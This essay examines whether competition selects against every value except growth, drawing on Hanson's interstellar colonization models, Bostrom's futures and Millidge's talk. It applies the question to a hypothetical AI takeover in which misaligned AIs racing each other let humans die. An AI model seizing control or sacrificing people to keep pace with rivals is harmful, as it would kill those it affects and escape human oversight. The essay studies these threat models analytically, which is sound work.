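# Does competitive expansion select against every value except growth, and would that stop AIs from sparing humans?

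## The argument, its premises and how to test them

Some writers on space colonization and the far future argue that unlimited competition gradually eliminates every value except growth. Agents that put all their resources into expanding outgrow agents that spend some on art, leisure, nature or the welfare of others, and eventually own nearly everything. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) presents an economic version of this argument about interstellar settlers. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes minds that drop consciousness and play because neither helps them compete. More recently, the argument has been used in a narrower debate about what would happen to people if AIs took over.

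If a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, gained control of everything, its factories and power plants would by default make Earth unlivable. Sparing humans means using resources, or accepting delay, so that living humans survive when an AI has the power to let them die. But the AI would eventually own a great many stars, and *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that sparing humans would require giving up well under a billionth of that total. For a person earning $50,000 a year, a billionth of annual income is a two-hundredth of a cent. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore spare them.

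An AI that does not care about humans at all would not spare them, even if doing so took few resources. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares Earth's sunlight to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he does not hand over just because he could spare it. With an AI like that, humans die whether or not it has rivals. The argument from competition matters if some slight care exists. Redwood Research guesses that this is perhaps 85% likely, counting both the AI's own care and compensation from other parties who care. It then puts the chance that slight care would not be enough at around 20%. The AI might be impatient, or might never get around to such a tiny priority. Or several AIs might be in an industrial race they cannot coordinate to slow, where keeping humans alive would take a substantial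 fraction of the resources of any one AI that tried.

Sparing humans could reduce the resources that AIs eventually get by only a billionth in total, yet reduce one AI's share by a substantial fraction. Suppose it delays an AI's expansion by a month. An AI without rivals loses almost nothing, because nearly all of the stars will still be there a month later. But if an AI has rivals, and everyone's stock of machines and energy doubles each month, an AI that pauses for a month ends it half the size of a rival it used to match. If that gap determines who gets everything else, the AI that paused loses most of what it could have gained, even though the AIs together still lose only a billionth.

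### How selection works

A selection effect is a change in how common different types are, caused by some types growing or spreading faster than others, whether or not anyone intends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970: individuals have different traits, those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey and have long-legged cubs. None of the conditions requires genes, so companies or computer programs could in principle meet them too.

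To illustrate the effect, suppose two types of AI start with equal resources. The grower reinvests everything and grows 10% a year. The spender puts a tenth of its gains into something it likes and grows 9% a year. The spender holds 29% of the total after a century, about 1% after 500 years, and about one part in 9,000 after 1,000 years. Its share shrinks even though nobody attacks it and its own resources grow more than 5,000-fold in the first century.

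The time this takes depends on the gap between the growth rates. If the gap is a thousandth of a percentage point instead of one point, the spender needs about 500,000 years to fall to 1% of the total. Its share also keeps falling only if the spending recurs. A spender that gives up 1% of its stock once, and then grows at the full 10%, stays 1% behind the grower forever and keeps just under half of the total. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether sparing humans would slow an AI's growth every year or use up resources only once.

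Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that if one lineage of AI systems (many copies that share a policy) has a higher long-run growth rate than another, it eventually outnumbers the other by any factor. The long-run rate is compounded, so a lineage that grows fast in most years but collapses in a bad one can end up outnumbered by a slower, steadier one.

In their model, an AI that helps humans gives up a fraction of the resources it could have used to multiply. If humans reward and rescue all AIs alike, selection favors AIs that never help, however small that fraction is. A larger and richer human population doesn't change this, because the AIs that never helped share the benefit. But if humans can tell which AIs help, and the extra reward for helping makes up for the resources given up, selection favors AIs that help all the time. A value that diverts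 resources from growth is therefore a disadvantage only if nothing compensates for the loss.

Selection also does not always end with one type left. The Lewontin conditions allow cases where each of two types does better when it is rare, so the two settle into a stable mix. Selection can also fail because of how traits are inherited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha noted that the parents with the most offspring must be the ones whose offspring resemble them. If an AI outgrew all its rivals but then built successors with quite different aims, its success would not spread its own aims.

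### Values, strategies and two ways of losing

Selection acts on what agents do, which depends on their strategy as well as their values. An agent's values are what it ultimately wants to use its resources for, and its strategy is how it gets and keeps those resources. The sum above didn't separate the two. The spender valued something besides growth and spent on it straight away, but an agent with the same values could have waited.

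Deferral means competing as hard as a pure grower now and using the resources gained for one's own values later. Strategy-stealing, a related idea, means copying a rival's way of gaining resources while keeping one's own final aims. If these work, selection removes the habit of using resources early but not the values that motivated it. They look hardest to pull off against a locust, an agent that values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, because it will burn resources that others hoped to keep. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) groups strategies, goals and plans together as "personalities", which is convenient for predicting who ends up at a frontier but blurs the difference between an agent's values and its strategy.

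Competition can also change what agents do without replacing any of them. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as an example. Farmers got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a milder effect, in which the more conscientious competitors lower their standards to keep up. Bostrom points out that powers which expect to lose may even cut back on what they value before anyone overruns them.

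An agent can suppress most of its values for a time and still act on them later. One that gives up music for a million years can still build concert halls afterwards. But it cannot bring back people who died in the meantime, so the argument about sparing humans needs its own premises.

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and pursue things worth having for their own sake, could also lose in two ways. They might run out of resources and die out, or their numbers might hold steady while their share of the world's wealth shrinks toward nothing. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because of all the good that the lost resources could have done. For bare human survival, though, a shrinking share could be enough. An AI with a ten-thousandth of the solar system's energy would have far more than it needed to keep everyone alive, provided nobody took Earth away from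 it. That is a big condition, and Bostrom doubts that slow growers could hold off fast ones indefinitely.

### The premises

The general argument has five premises.

1. Agents differ in what they value, and some put growth ahead of everything else.
2. Agents pass their values on to their copies and successors.
3. Spending on ends other than growth slows an agent's growth, and nothing pays the agent back.
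4. Nobody enforces limits on growth or protects slow growers from fast ones.
5. The contest lasts long enough for differences in growth to add up.

If all five premises hold, agents that spend resources on goals other than growth shrink to a negligible share of the total, or disappear if agents focused on growth can take those resources.

Hanson stated most of these premises as assumptions. He supposed that settlers have diverse or changeable values, that colonies are free to act on them, that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed "oases" (his word for concentrated resources such as stars), and that settlement has gone on long enough for selection to determine behavior at the frontier. He added that other assumptions would also be reasonable. Bostrom was more tentative and wrote that there is no strong reason for or against thinking evolution heads this way by default.

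Digital minds could use error-correcting codes to copy themselves almost perfectly. This supports premise 2 by making inheritance very reliable, but it also makes new pure growers less likely to appear by accident. Bostrom thinks slow growers would still be outcompeted if a few pure growers were there from the start, and he expects learning and self-modification to produce more pure growers anyway.

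Premise 4 can fail in several ways. Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top level, could keep evolution in check, because a local power that favored other values over output would lose ground to neighbors that did not. His definition is loose enough to include a stable alliance or a self-enforcing moral code. Assadi lists three ways to escape this pressure: world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a defensive advantage so strong that a power can ignore how fast its neighbors grow. The third does not require a singleton, since a power that can always hold what it has can safely grow slowly, though it will still miss out on whatever remains unclaimed.

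On premise 5, Assadi suggests that selection hasn't finished because modern technology changes too quickly. The most competitive way of organizing a society keeps changing before any one way can replace the others. If technology eventually stops improving, selection would have enough time to finish.

Three further premises take the argument from values in general to living people.

6. Sparing humans is a spending of this kind, so it slows the AI that does it.
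7. It cannot be put off until the race is over.
8. The cost falls while the race is still undecided, and it is large enough to affect who wins.

Premise 7 is less certain than it sounds. An AI might keep people in a shelter while its industry ruined the rest of the planet, or it might scan their brains and run them as software. Redwood Research counts scanning as death unless the person would accept it on reflection.

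Human extinction could follow from these premises in two ways. In the first, AIs that spare humans fall behind and AIs that do not take over. In the second, an AI that cares slightly about humans sees that sparing them would make it fall behind, so it lets them die. The second assumes much less. It could happen in a single race lasting a few years, without selection among AIs, inheritance or long compounding, as long as at least one serious competitor is willing to let humans die. Premises 2 and 5 are therefore essential to the general argument about the far future but less important to the human case, where premise 8 can largely replace them.

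The premises are correlated, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Rivals that cannot agree on limits (premise 4) are more likely to be still racing when the cost of sparing humans falls (premise 8). Assadi handles this by estimating the probability of each condition given the ones before it.

### The tests

Seven tests cover the eight premises, starting with the general argument and moving toward the human case.

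| What has to be true | Premises | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A race for unclaimed stars goes to those who put everything into the race | 3, 4, 5 | The argument loses its clearest worked case, and settlers could keep other ends at little cost |
| Competition removes costly values in general, care for others included | 3 | Some values survive because they pay their way, and care for humans might be one of them |
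| Agents cannot compete first and pursue their values later | 3, 7 | Agents with other values may still own the future, but people alive during the race gain only if sparing them can wait too |
| AI systems differ in their values and pass them on | 1, 2 | Long-run selection among AIs has nothing to work on, though a single short race could still kill people |
| Sparing humans has a real cost that cannot wait | 6, 7 | An AI that cares slightly can spare humans and stay level with its rivals |
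| The cost falls during the race and is large enough to change the winner | 5, 8 | The AI pays, and wins or loses just as it would have anyway |
| Rival AIs cannot agree to share the cost | 4 | All of them accept the same delay, and competition stops being a reason to let humans die |

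## What a race for unclaimed stars rewards

Hanson's 1998 model is the clearest worked example of the general argument. It describes a wave of settlers moving outward from a single origin. A seed, a probe carrying what a colony needs to start, lands at an oasis such as a star and builds up machines and energy supplies. The colony later launches its own seeds, which fly past many nearer stars before landing.

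As noted above, Hanson assumes varied values, independent colonies, no property rights in empty oases and a long-running wave. He also assumes that whoever lands at an oasis first keeps it, and that technology has stopped improving, which he finds plausible once settlers know the laws of physics well and have explored most possible designs. He starts with identical oases, but most of his results still hold when they differ.

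### The condition at the leading edge

Let R be the resources a colony has when it launches, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight on average. The colony launches R/C seeds, and the number that arrive is

G = R / (C × A)

Hanson uses "generational growth", or G, for the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. If G is a half, the lineage dies out. A colony can raise G by waiting longer to launch its seeds, which gives it more resources, or by aiming at nearer stars, so that fewer seeds are lost. Both choices slow its advance. Let x be the length of one hop and T the time from one landing to the next, including both growth and flight. The leading edge of the wave advances at the greatest speed, x/T, for which G is at least 1.

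At a stable front, G is exactly 1. Each colony there may launch thousands or trillions of seeds, but on average only one founds another colony. Suppose G were 2 and one seed in 1,000 survived a flight of 100 light-years. If every light-year is equally dangerous, about one in 2,000 would survive 110 light-years, so each colony could send its seeds 10% farther and still replace itself. Or, if its resources double every year, it could launch a year early. A lineage that did either would become the new front, and its rivals could do the same until no colony had seeds to spare.

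A colony at the edge of the expansion therefore has no resources to spare. If it spends some on music or a nature reserve, it either launches too few seeds to replace itself or falls behind other colonies while it makes up the loss. A colonist who loves music can keep up only by putting music off until later.

The race rewards settlers for putting vast resources into each seed, as long as those resources help it reach the next star. Hanson's result about hardened seeds illustrates how far this could go. If a seed faces half the usual risk in each light-year, its chance of surviving the whole flight is the square root of a plain seed's chance. So if one plain seed in a trillion survives, one in a million of these hardened seeds does, and halving the risk again raises that to one in a thousand. Since a million seeds with half the risk are worth as much as a trillion plain ones, a colony would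 put up to a million times as many resources into each seed to achieve the first halving.

The race doesn't reward leaving as soon as possible either. If danger per light-year is constant, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow. While resources are still multiplying quickly, waiting a little longer gains them more distance than they lose by the delay. Hanson also finds that colonists in a steadily moving wave have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. They would fund a very long project if it benefited colonists at the front, but not if it benefited only those who stayed behind.

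### What a 1% diversion costs

Hanson doesn't calculate how far a small luxury would set a colony back, so the numbers here are a separate illustration. Suppose a colony's resources double every year, and just before launch it uses 1% of them on something it enjoys. Recovering that 1% takes about 5.3 days. If each hop takes 100 years from one landing to the next, the delay reduces the speed of expansion by 0.0145%. A wave moving at close to the speed of light would lag by 14.5 light-years after crossing 100,000 light-years, which is roughly the width of the Milky Way, and by 1.45 million light-years after 10 billion.

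The colony could instead launch on time with 1% fewer seeds. An average of only 0.99 seeds per colony would then survive. After 100 hops, the lineage would be 37% as large as it would otherwise have been, and after 1,000 hops, about 1/23,000 as large.

As with the spender in the earlier calculation, the loss matters because it recurs. Its size depends on how fast resources are growing at launch. Since colonists wait for growth to slow, the doubling time by then could be much longer than a year. If it is ten years, diverting the same 1% delays the lineage by 53 days per hop, and the total lag is ten times as large. Longer hops reduce the total lag because there are fewer stops. With 10,000-year hops and a one-year doubling time, a lineage that diverts 1% at every stop crosses the Milky Way only about 53 days late.

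### How many stops a wave would make

Whether small handicaps have time to add up therefore depends partly on what spacecraft can do. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that settlers would need very few stops. A probe coasts through empty space without using fuel, so reaching a distant galaxy takes little more fuel than reaching a near one, though the flight is longer.

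"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a launch from our own solar system. Machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, which powers fixed launchers. The launchers fire two probes at each of about 760 million galaxies at 80% of light speed. If each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself, and a fusion rocket to slow it down, the whole launch takes about six hours of the Sun's output. If the machine weighs 500 tonnes, the launch takes 11,400 years of that output. When a probe arrives in a galaxy, it builds more probes and sends them directly to the stars there. Two or three stages of launches are enough to reach every star within range.

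With three stops instead of a thousand, the colony in the example ends up 16 days behind, or keeps 97% of its numbers. New types of settler would also have few chances to appear along the way. Armstrong and Sandberg use this point against Hanson's 1998 model, concluding that settlers would not tend to evolve toward wasting resources and that whoever started the project could control it more easily.

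In his 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson instead assumes that nobody can build a seed that travels a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage. Seeds fail more often the farther they go, so the fastest way to cover a long distance is to stop frequently and rebuild.

The disagreement is largely about dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 such probes would have to set out for the most distant reachable galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so if dangerous grains were ten times as common, it would go from 31 to roughly 700 trillion. They call dust and rocket efficiency the two weakest parts of their design, and they accept that ten times as much large-grained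 dust would make it hard to leave our local group of galaxies. Space inside galaxies is dustier, so they suggest that the probes might first need staging points outside the Milky Way.

Stopping can also be worthwhile when long flights are safe. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) gives the example of a group that can travel at only 55% of light speed and wants to reach a target 200 light-years away. Going straight there takes 361 years. If the group first spends a few years or decades settling nearby stars and collecting their resources, it can launch much faster probes and get there in 214 years. On the longest journeys, the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe, and stopping every billion years to speed up again extends the reach of a half-light-speed probe by 86%. Such stops add anywhere from a few generations to a few dozen to the wave. Hanson's argument requires far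 more generations than that if the handicap is as small as 1%.

Better measurements of large dust grains and tests of shielding at high speed would greatly narrow the estimates of how far probes can travel and survive. If most probes can survive a flight of millions of light-years, selection acts over only a few generations. If hardly any can survive a flight of a thousand light-years, a wave of expansion needs at least a hundred stops to cross the galaxy and would have great difficulty crossing between galaxies. For now, the long-flight design looks physically possible, so Hanson's assumption of many generations needs support.

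### Whether the race burns most of what is there

Hanson compared the passing wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly alone. His 1998 model covers resources that settlers can use quickly. It doesn't estimate what share of the universe's resources competition would destroy, though his title suggests most of them. Colonists at the front leave behind anything that grows more slowly than the minimum rate they will accept. Some oases escape altogether, which Hanson offers as a possible reason our solar system looks untouched.

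Colonists might be able to use only a tiny part of a star's energy quickly. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. If a colony captured all its light for a century and used it to launch seeds, it would use a hundred-millionth of the energy the star gives off in its lifetime. Colonists could waste much more if they could convert the star's matter directly into energy, because they could then burn the whole star quickly.

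Sandberg assumes they have that ability and asks how much a race for speed would consume. If a fraction f of the available mass becomes probes and the rest becomes energy to accelerate them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The travel times and probe numbers below follow from that formula.

| Share of mass burned for energy | Speed (share of light speed) | Years to cross 100,000 light-years | Probes, if the first row has 50 |
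|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 115,470 | 50 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 100,504 | 10 |
| 99% | 99.995% | 100,005 | 1 |

Going from the second row to the third takes ten times as much mass per probe and saves 499 years out of about 100,000. So small a gain for so much mass doesn't by itself stop a race, because if the first to land gets the whole star, arriving 499 years early is as good as arriving 10,000 years early. Sandberg calculates that, over a billion light-years, a gain of one billionth of light speed is worth a year's delay.

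A physical limit on speed could stop the race, because once every competitor is flying as fast as matter can survive, burning more energy for speed gains nothing. Gas in space hits a fast probe like a beam of protons and heats it. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube reaches the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, and a long thin cylinder at about 99.995%. Dust sets another limit, though heavier probes can raise it. The probe also has to slow down when it arrives. To stop from 99.5% of light speed, even a probe with a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light must weigh about 20 times as much as its payload.

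Sandberg concludes that settlers would use only a very small share of the reachable resources to reach high speeds. At 96% of light speed, the mass-energy of one solar system could send around 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes, about the mass of a large asteroid, to each of ten billion stars. His result fits best with long flights from a few launch sites. If seeds have to stop every hundred light-years, they need energy to accelerate again after each stop, and in Hanson's model settlers consume all the resources they can quickly use at each one.

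Racers who have all reached the speed limit might compete by sending more probes. Sandberg compares these to "lottery tickets", since each extra probe is another chance that a racer's own gets through while a rival's breaks down. This could waste far more than speed does. In a standard economic model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equally strong sides competing for a star would each spend a quarter of its value, or half in total. Ten equal sides would together spend 90%. The model assumes that every side has enough resources to spend that much and that more probes always mean a better chance, and neither is certain in space.

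Competition might also favor settlers who avoid this kind of waste. Hanson suggests that an intense race could select for groups of colonies that cooperate closely, keep outsiders away and make sure their seeds don't aim at the same star. Sandberg is less reassuring overall, because nobody can enforce an agreement across great distances, and settlers who leave without good ground rules could still waste a great deal. He adds that resources may be up to 10³⁰ times more useful in the far future, so even an early fight that uses up only part of them could be a serious loss.

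On present evidence, a race for speed alone probably leaves most resources intact. Contests over who lands at each star could use up much more, but these calculations don't show how much.

### Who holds the stars behind the front

Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the leading edge, so the winners at the edge need not end up with most of it. Filling in the space behind the edge matters too. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares civilizations by the speed of their probe front and by the time they take to fully occupy a region after the probes arrive. Unless one civilization's strategy is better on both counts, the ranking can change over time.

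In one of its examples, a front moves at 52% of light speed and takes 100 million years to occupy what it reaches, while another moves at 50% and takes 10 million years. With nobody else in the way, the slower front would hold more space for the first 2.35 billion years, and the faster one would hold more after that.

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson also considers when settlers would escape control from home. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, a group that breaks the rules and leaves risks pursuit by a richer, better-equipped force. Once growth at home slows, pursuers lose that advantage. Settlers who have left fast enough can stay ahead of them, and threats or rewards from the center stop working. In the 1998 model, slowing growth also gives settlers the best reason to leave, so they would want to go at about the time their government was losing its power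 to direct them.

A central power might respond by getting everywhere first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could send out "police probes" that settle quietly around the universe and prevent anyone else from taking over. They think the launch would take few resources, which makes this a real alternative to Hanson's free-for-all, but the group would have to act before its rivals left.

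Hanson saw a chance of "at least 5 percent" that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. That is a modest claim for a model that people sometimes treat as the default future, though he meant the chapter partly as a simple baseline for comparing other scenarios. He does think that one or two colonists determined to win whatever the sacrifice could supply the variety his analysis needs, if the race went on long enough.

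If every colonist chased the front, the region behind it would be left with abandoned colonies and wrecked seeds, and its best resources would be gone. But if settlers stayed at even a few stars, they could develop those and then spread to the deserted ones nearby. Before long, almost every star worth settling in the region would be occupied again.

A lineage can leave a few settlers behind without losing its place at the front. Suppose it devotes 1% of its resources to them, but only at one stop in a thousand. Over 1,000 hops, its numbers fall by about 1% compared with a lineage that never leaves anyone behind. It keeps almost the same position at the edge and also gets the interior. Hanson says that the race selects against staying put "only weakly", and that the behavior of those who stay could therefore be fairly arbitrary. They might build cities and concert halls, or something nobody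 today would value, and selection at the front would neither favor nor remove kindness among them.

They might also be hard to dislodge. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to attack across interstellar space. Sandberg argues that owners who can turn matter into energy could destroy their resources before an invader got them, which makes invasion pointless for anyone who only wants the resources. Neither argument applies well to an attacker who wants to destroy, and Hanson thinks long-distance weapons for that purpose might be practical.

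### Earth's place in the wave

Earth is at the origin of such a wave, so the selection Hanson describes happens elsewhere, at the front. After a thousand hops, the colonists there may care only about reaching the next star, but they are also about 100,000 light-years from Earth and moving farther away. Keeping people alive on Earth takes no resources from their launches, and they have little reason to come back.

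Suppose a lineage gives up 1% of its resources to look after Earth before its first launch from the solar system, and never does so again. It leaves 5.3 days late and arrives 5.3 days late everywhere, whether it has crossed one galaxy or a thousand. In the earlier example, where a colony gives up 1% at every stop, the lag grew to 14.5 light-years by the far side of the Milky Way. Here it is still about a seventieth of a light-year. Five days could matter against a rival leaving the same solar system for the same stars at the same time, but that race is between neighbors and doesn't depend on what happens at a distant frontier. Whoever stayed at home would handle any later upkeep, and the race selects only weakly there.

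The more serious danger to Earth comes before anyone leaves. In the model, colonists who want to win wait until growth at home slows because they are running out of the best local resources. Earth's surface and the sunlight that reaches it could be among the things they use up. But several of Hanson's assumptions don't apply yet. Technology is probably still improving, rivals can still reach and threaten one another, and no long series of colonies has selected the people or AIs in charge. The frontier model gives no reason to expect those in charge to be ruthless, though the aims they started with or pressure from a rival might make them so.

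Later settlers are a smaller worry. In his 1998 paper, Hanson says that perhaps his most serious omission is slower waves of colonists who can live on what the first wave left. A second wave that starts from the same place and moves at less than 79% of the first one's speed covers less than half the volume the first wave does, but that includes the origin. A well-developed solar system could probably keep such settlers out, but people on an Earth without much industry could not. Their safety would depend on who held the rest of the solar system and whether those owners wanted them alive.

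## Which values competition removes and which it keeps

In Hanson's model of the colonization frontier, competition favors spending resources on tougher seeds rather than on music. But few traits help in a race between probes. Minds that also trade, learn and form alliances might benefit from curiosity, loyalty or even art, so the model can't show which human values would last among them.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

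In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution and history have led to better things so far, they will continue to do so. He thinks the record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to study their planet's past would still live on one of the other 0.1% and see a long run of success. Even if the rise of intelligence was almost inevitable, the next stage could go badly.

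His first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", begins with uploads, which are human minds scanned from brains and run as software. Uploads copy themselves, and engineers gradually learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can rent arithmetic from a specialist firm, then language, and finally a service that manages its life by reading its goals and making its decisions. Some uploads enjoy doing these things themselves, but they are less efficient and fall behind those that outsource.

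This process might leave no conscious beings. People generally assume that a corporation has no experiences beyond those of the people in it, and a cluster of rented modules might have none at all. If nothing in the economy is conscious, its wealth and technology benefit no one. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological beings, since he would value a conscious machine too.

The scenario depends on the most efficient clusters being unlike a human mind, and he accepts that they might instead resemble one. A math module may have to fit its language module so closely that the best package is roughly human. But human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect to other brains at high speed. Without those limits, the best design could be very different. The scenario also depends on these new designs lacking consciousness,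 which he treats only as a possibility.

In the second scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers are conscious but have given up nearly everything people enjoy. Humor, love, games and parenting helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the winners might instead do dull, repetitive work without stopping, to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

The workers might not be miserable. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun* (Bostrom 2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warns readers not to judge this by how they themselves would feel in such a job. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the same part of the book, lists reasons the workers could be happier than expected: selection would probably favor minds that like work, and software doesn't suffer injuries. It is unclear whether happiness would make them more productive. Even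 if it did, a world of contented drudges would, by the 2004 paper's account, lack most of what makes life worth living.

### Why present comforts are weak evidence

Bostrom argues that competition could still eliminate leisure, even though people have always competed and still take holidays. He describes present human life as an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's inherited desires no longer match what would spread their genes. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries also have far fewer children than they could support.

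If technology and society stood still, selection would probably catch up with contraception. People might come to want descendants for their own sake or develop an instinctive dislike of contraception. Culture could raise birth rates faster than genetic change. A 1953 study found that the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman. If every child survived and later generations kept the same birth rate, the group would grow about 3.4-million-fold in ten generations.

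Slow reproduction also protects incomes, because average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood, so their numbers could double in days. Even if they doubled only once a month and the economy doubled in a year, far faster than it grows today, average income would fall to 1/2,048 of its starting level in that year. Bostrom expects unrestricted copying to drive income down until few uploads can afford another copy. Settling space would not help for long, because even settlers moving at light speed would gain resources much more slowly than an exponentially growing population would need them.

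This is a good reason not to extrapolate from two comfortable centuries, but it doesn't show which values would disappear. A population close to subsistence can't sustain many habits that don't help it survive or grow. People were already dancing and joking in the Pleistocene, long before modern incomes, so those habits may have helped them survive.

### Whether display could save art and play

Wit, music and lavish parties may have been useful as signals that a person was clever, rich or well connected. A peacock's tail is a similar signal. Only a healthy bird can carry such a burden, so it is hard to fake, and peahens have evolved to prefer males with impressive tails. If future minds also need to prove qualities that others can't see directly, they might keep some of these habits.

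Bostrom doubts that competition would preserve showy displays, though he can't rule it out. Many of the showiest displays in nature attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract. They may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most display unnecessary, just as a bank deciding on a loan checks the applicant's account statements and ignores their Rolex.

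Even if costly signals survived, they might have none of the value that people find in music or jokes. The Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest held potlatches at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Gang violence can be a costly signal too.

### When a shrinking share is a loss

Bostrom says it would be a disaster for his eudaemonic agents' share of the world to shrink, even if the agents survived. Suppose they keep 100 stars forever, but pure growers take another 10,000 that the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have settled. The eudaemonic agents then hold about 1% of these stars, and everything they would have done with the other 10,000 is lost. Enforcing property rights does not prevent this, because nobody owns the unsettled stars yet.

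If the eudaemonic agents could never have reached the 10,000 stars, their share would still fall to 1%, but they would have lost nothing. Bostrom allows for this, and thinks agents without consciousness could even do more good than harm if they added enough to the resources available to everyone else. The size of the harm therefore depends on what the growers take from others, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

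People who want worthwhile lives to continue could pay for them, but he doubts that a free market would protect such lives well enough. Powerful growers might rob their neighbors, either openly or by getting favorable laws passed. Some eudaemonic agents might gradually turn into growers, and their numbers would dwindle unless as many growers changed the other way. Free riding is also a problem. If a million people want a worthwhile future, each can see that one contribution hardly matters, so they may all spend their money on something else.

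Taxes and subsidies could change which ways of life succeed economically. For example, a tax on outsourcing could support minds that keep their own faculties, while still allowing outsourcing where it is most useful. Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could sustain such a policy against competitors.

Bostrom does not predict that competition will remove good values, and he recommends an agnostic view. To answer him, an optimist needs a positive reason to expect that good values will continue to give a competitive advantage.

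### Values that competition rewards

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* offers such a reason. The talk, from December 2025, is about a world with many competing AIs after AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can). Humans have values even though they evolved under Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they have barely enough to live on. Many people expect such competition to destroy every value.

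His simplest example is plankton. A great many species coexist, even though they float in much the same water and live on the same sunlight, where one might expect a single best species to displace the others. An organism can't spend the same energy on two abilities, which favors specialists, and each new species creates opportunities for others. When a species becomes very common, selection also favors organisms around it that can exploit or resist it. Plankton presumably have no values, so the example supports only the claim that fierce competition can preserve variety.

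Millidge argues that competition favors values that hold groups together, because a group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight one another. Affection leads animals to help companions who will help them later. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy discourages the large differences in power that would let one member ignore the rest. Play and curiosity are useful even to a solitary learner, because they lead it to try things whose benefits it can't foresee. Other mammals have similar drives, which suggests that they evolve repeatedly.

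Human societies then turn these drives into ideas such as duty, charity and justice and teach them to each generation. Millidge also points to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs live and trade together, and notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. That example is weaker because two centuries is a short period to judge from, and many of those societies industrialized early, which would have made them powerful anyway.

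Bostrom and Millidge both think people have these drives because the drives were once advantageous, but they disagree about whether the drives would be advantageous among AIs. Millidge lists conditions that would make this more likely. The agents should have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and they need something to gain by working together. They should also meet repeatedly, communicate well and remember who cheated.

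His least obvious condition is limited computing power. "Don't steal" is a rule of thumb that saves people from working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An agent that could always do that calculation accurately would not need the rule.

Millidge is unsure whether AIs would meet these conditions. One AI might become too powerful for the others to restrain, though it would have to be stronger than all of them combined, which is much harder than being stronger than any one of them. If AIs could read each other's minds, cheating might become impossible, and much of ordinary morality might then have no function. And if each AI cared about only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, they would have less to trade than people who want many things.

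### Cooperating without caring

Several readers who replied to the transcript thought AIs would cooperate without becoming anyone's friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* describes friendship as grounded in concern for another's welfare for the other's sake. An agent that helps a partner only because it expects something back lacks this concern.

One reader of Millidge's talk added that cooperating out of habit isn't the same as caring either. As a child, this reader always asked their parents for lifts, but dropped the habit almost at once when it stopped being useful. An AI might likewise cooperate for years without thinking about it, and still betray its partner soon after noticing that it would benefit from doing so.

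A good enough planner might not need curiosity or anger either. The middle column here follows Millidge, and the last gives possible substitutes.

| Drive | How it pays | Another way to get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Affection and friendship | Partners can rely on each other's help | Binding contracts, or reading a partner's code |
| Play and curiosity | A learner discovers things it could not have predicted | Planned experiments that nobody enjoys |
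| Anger and envy | Cheats expect punishment, and nobody becomes too powerful | Automatic penalties and agreed limits on power |

*Niceness is unnatural* makes the same point about kindness, arguing that our ancestors could have gained its benefits in many ways without being kind. Another reader of the talk observed that crabs and mice both walk, but on very different legs. Other intelligent social animals could likewise have evolved drives very different from ours.

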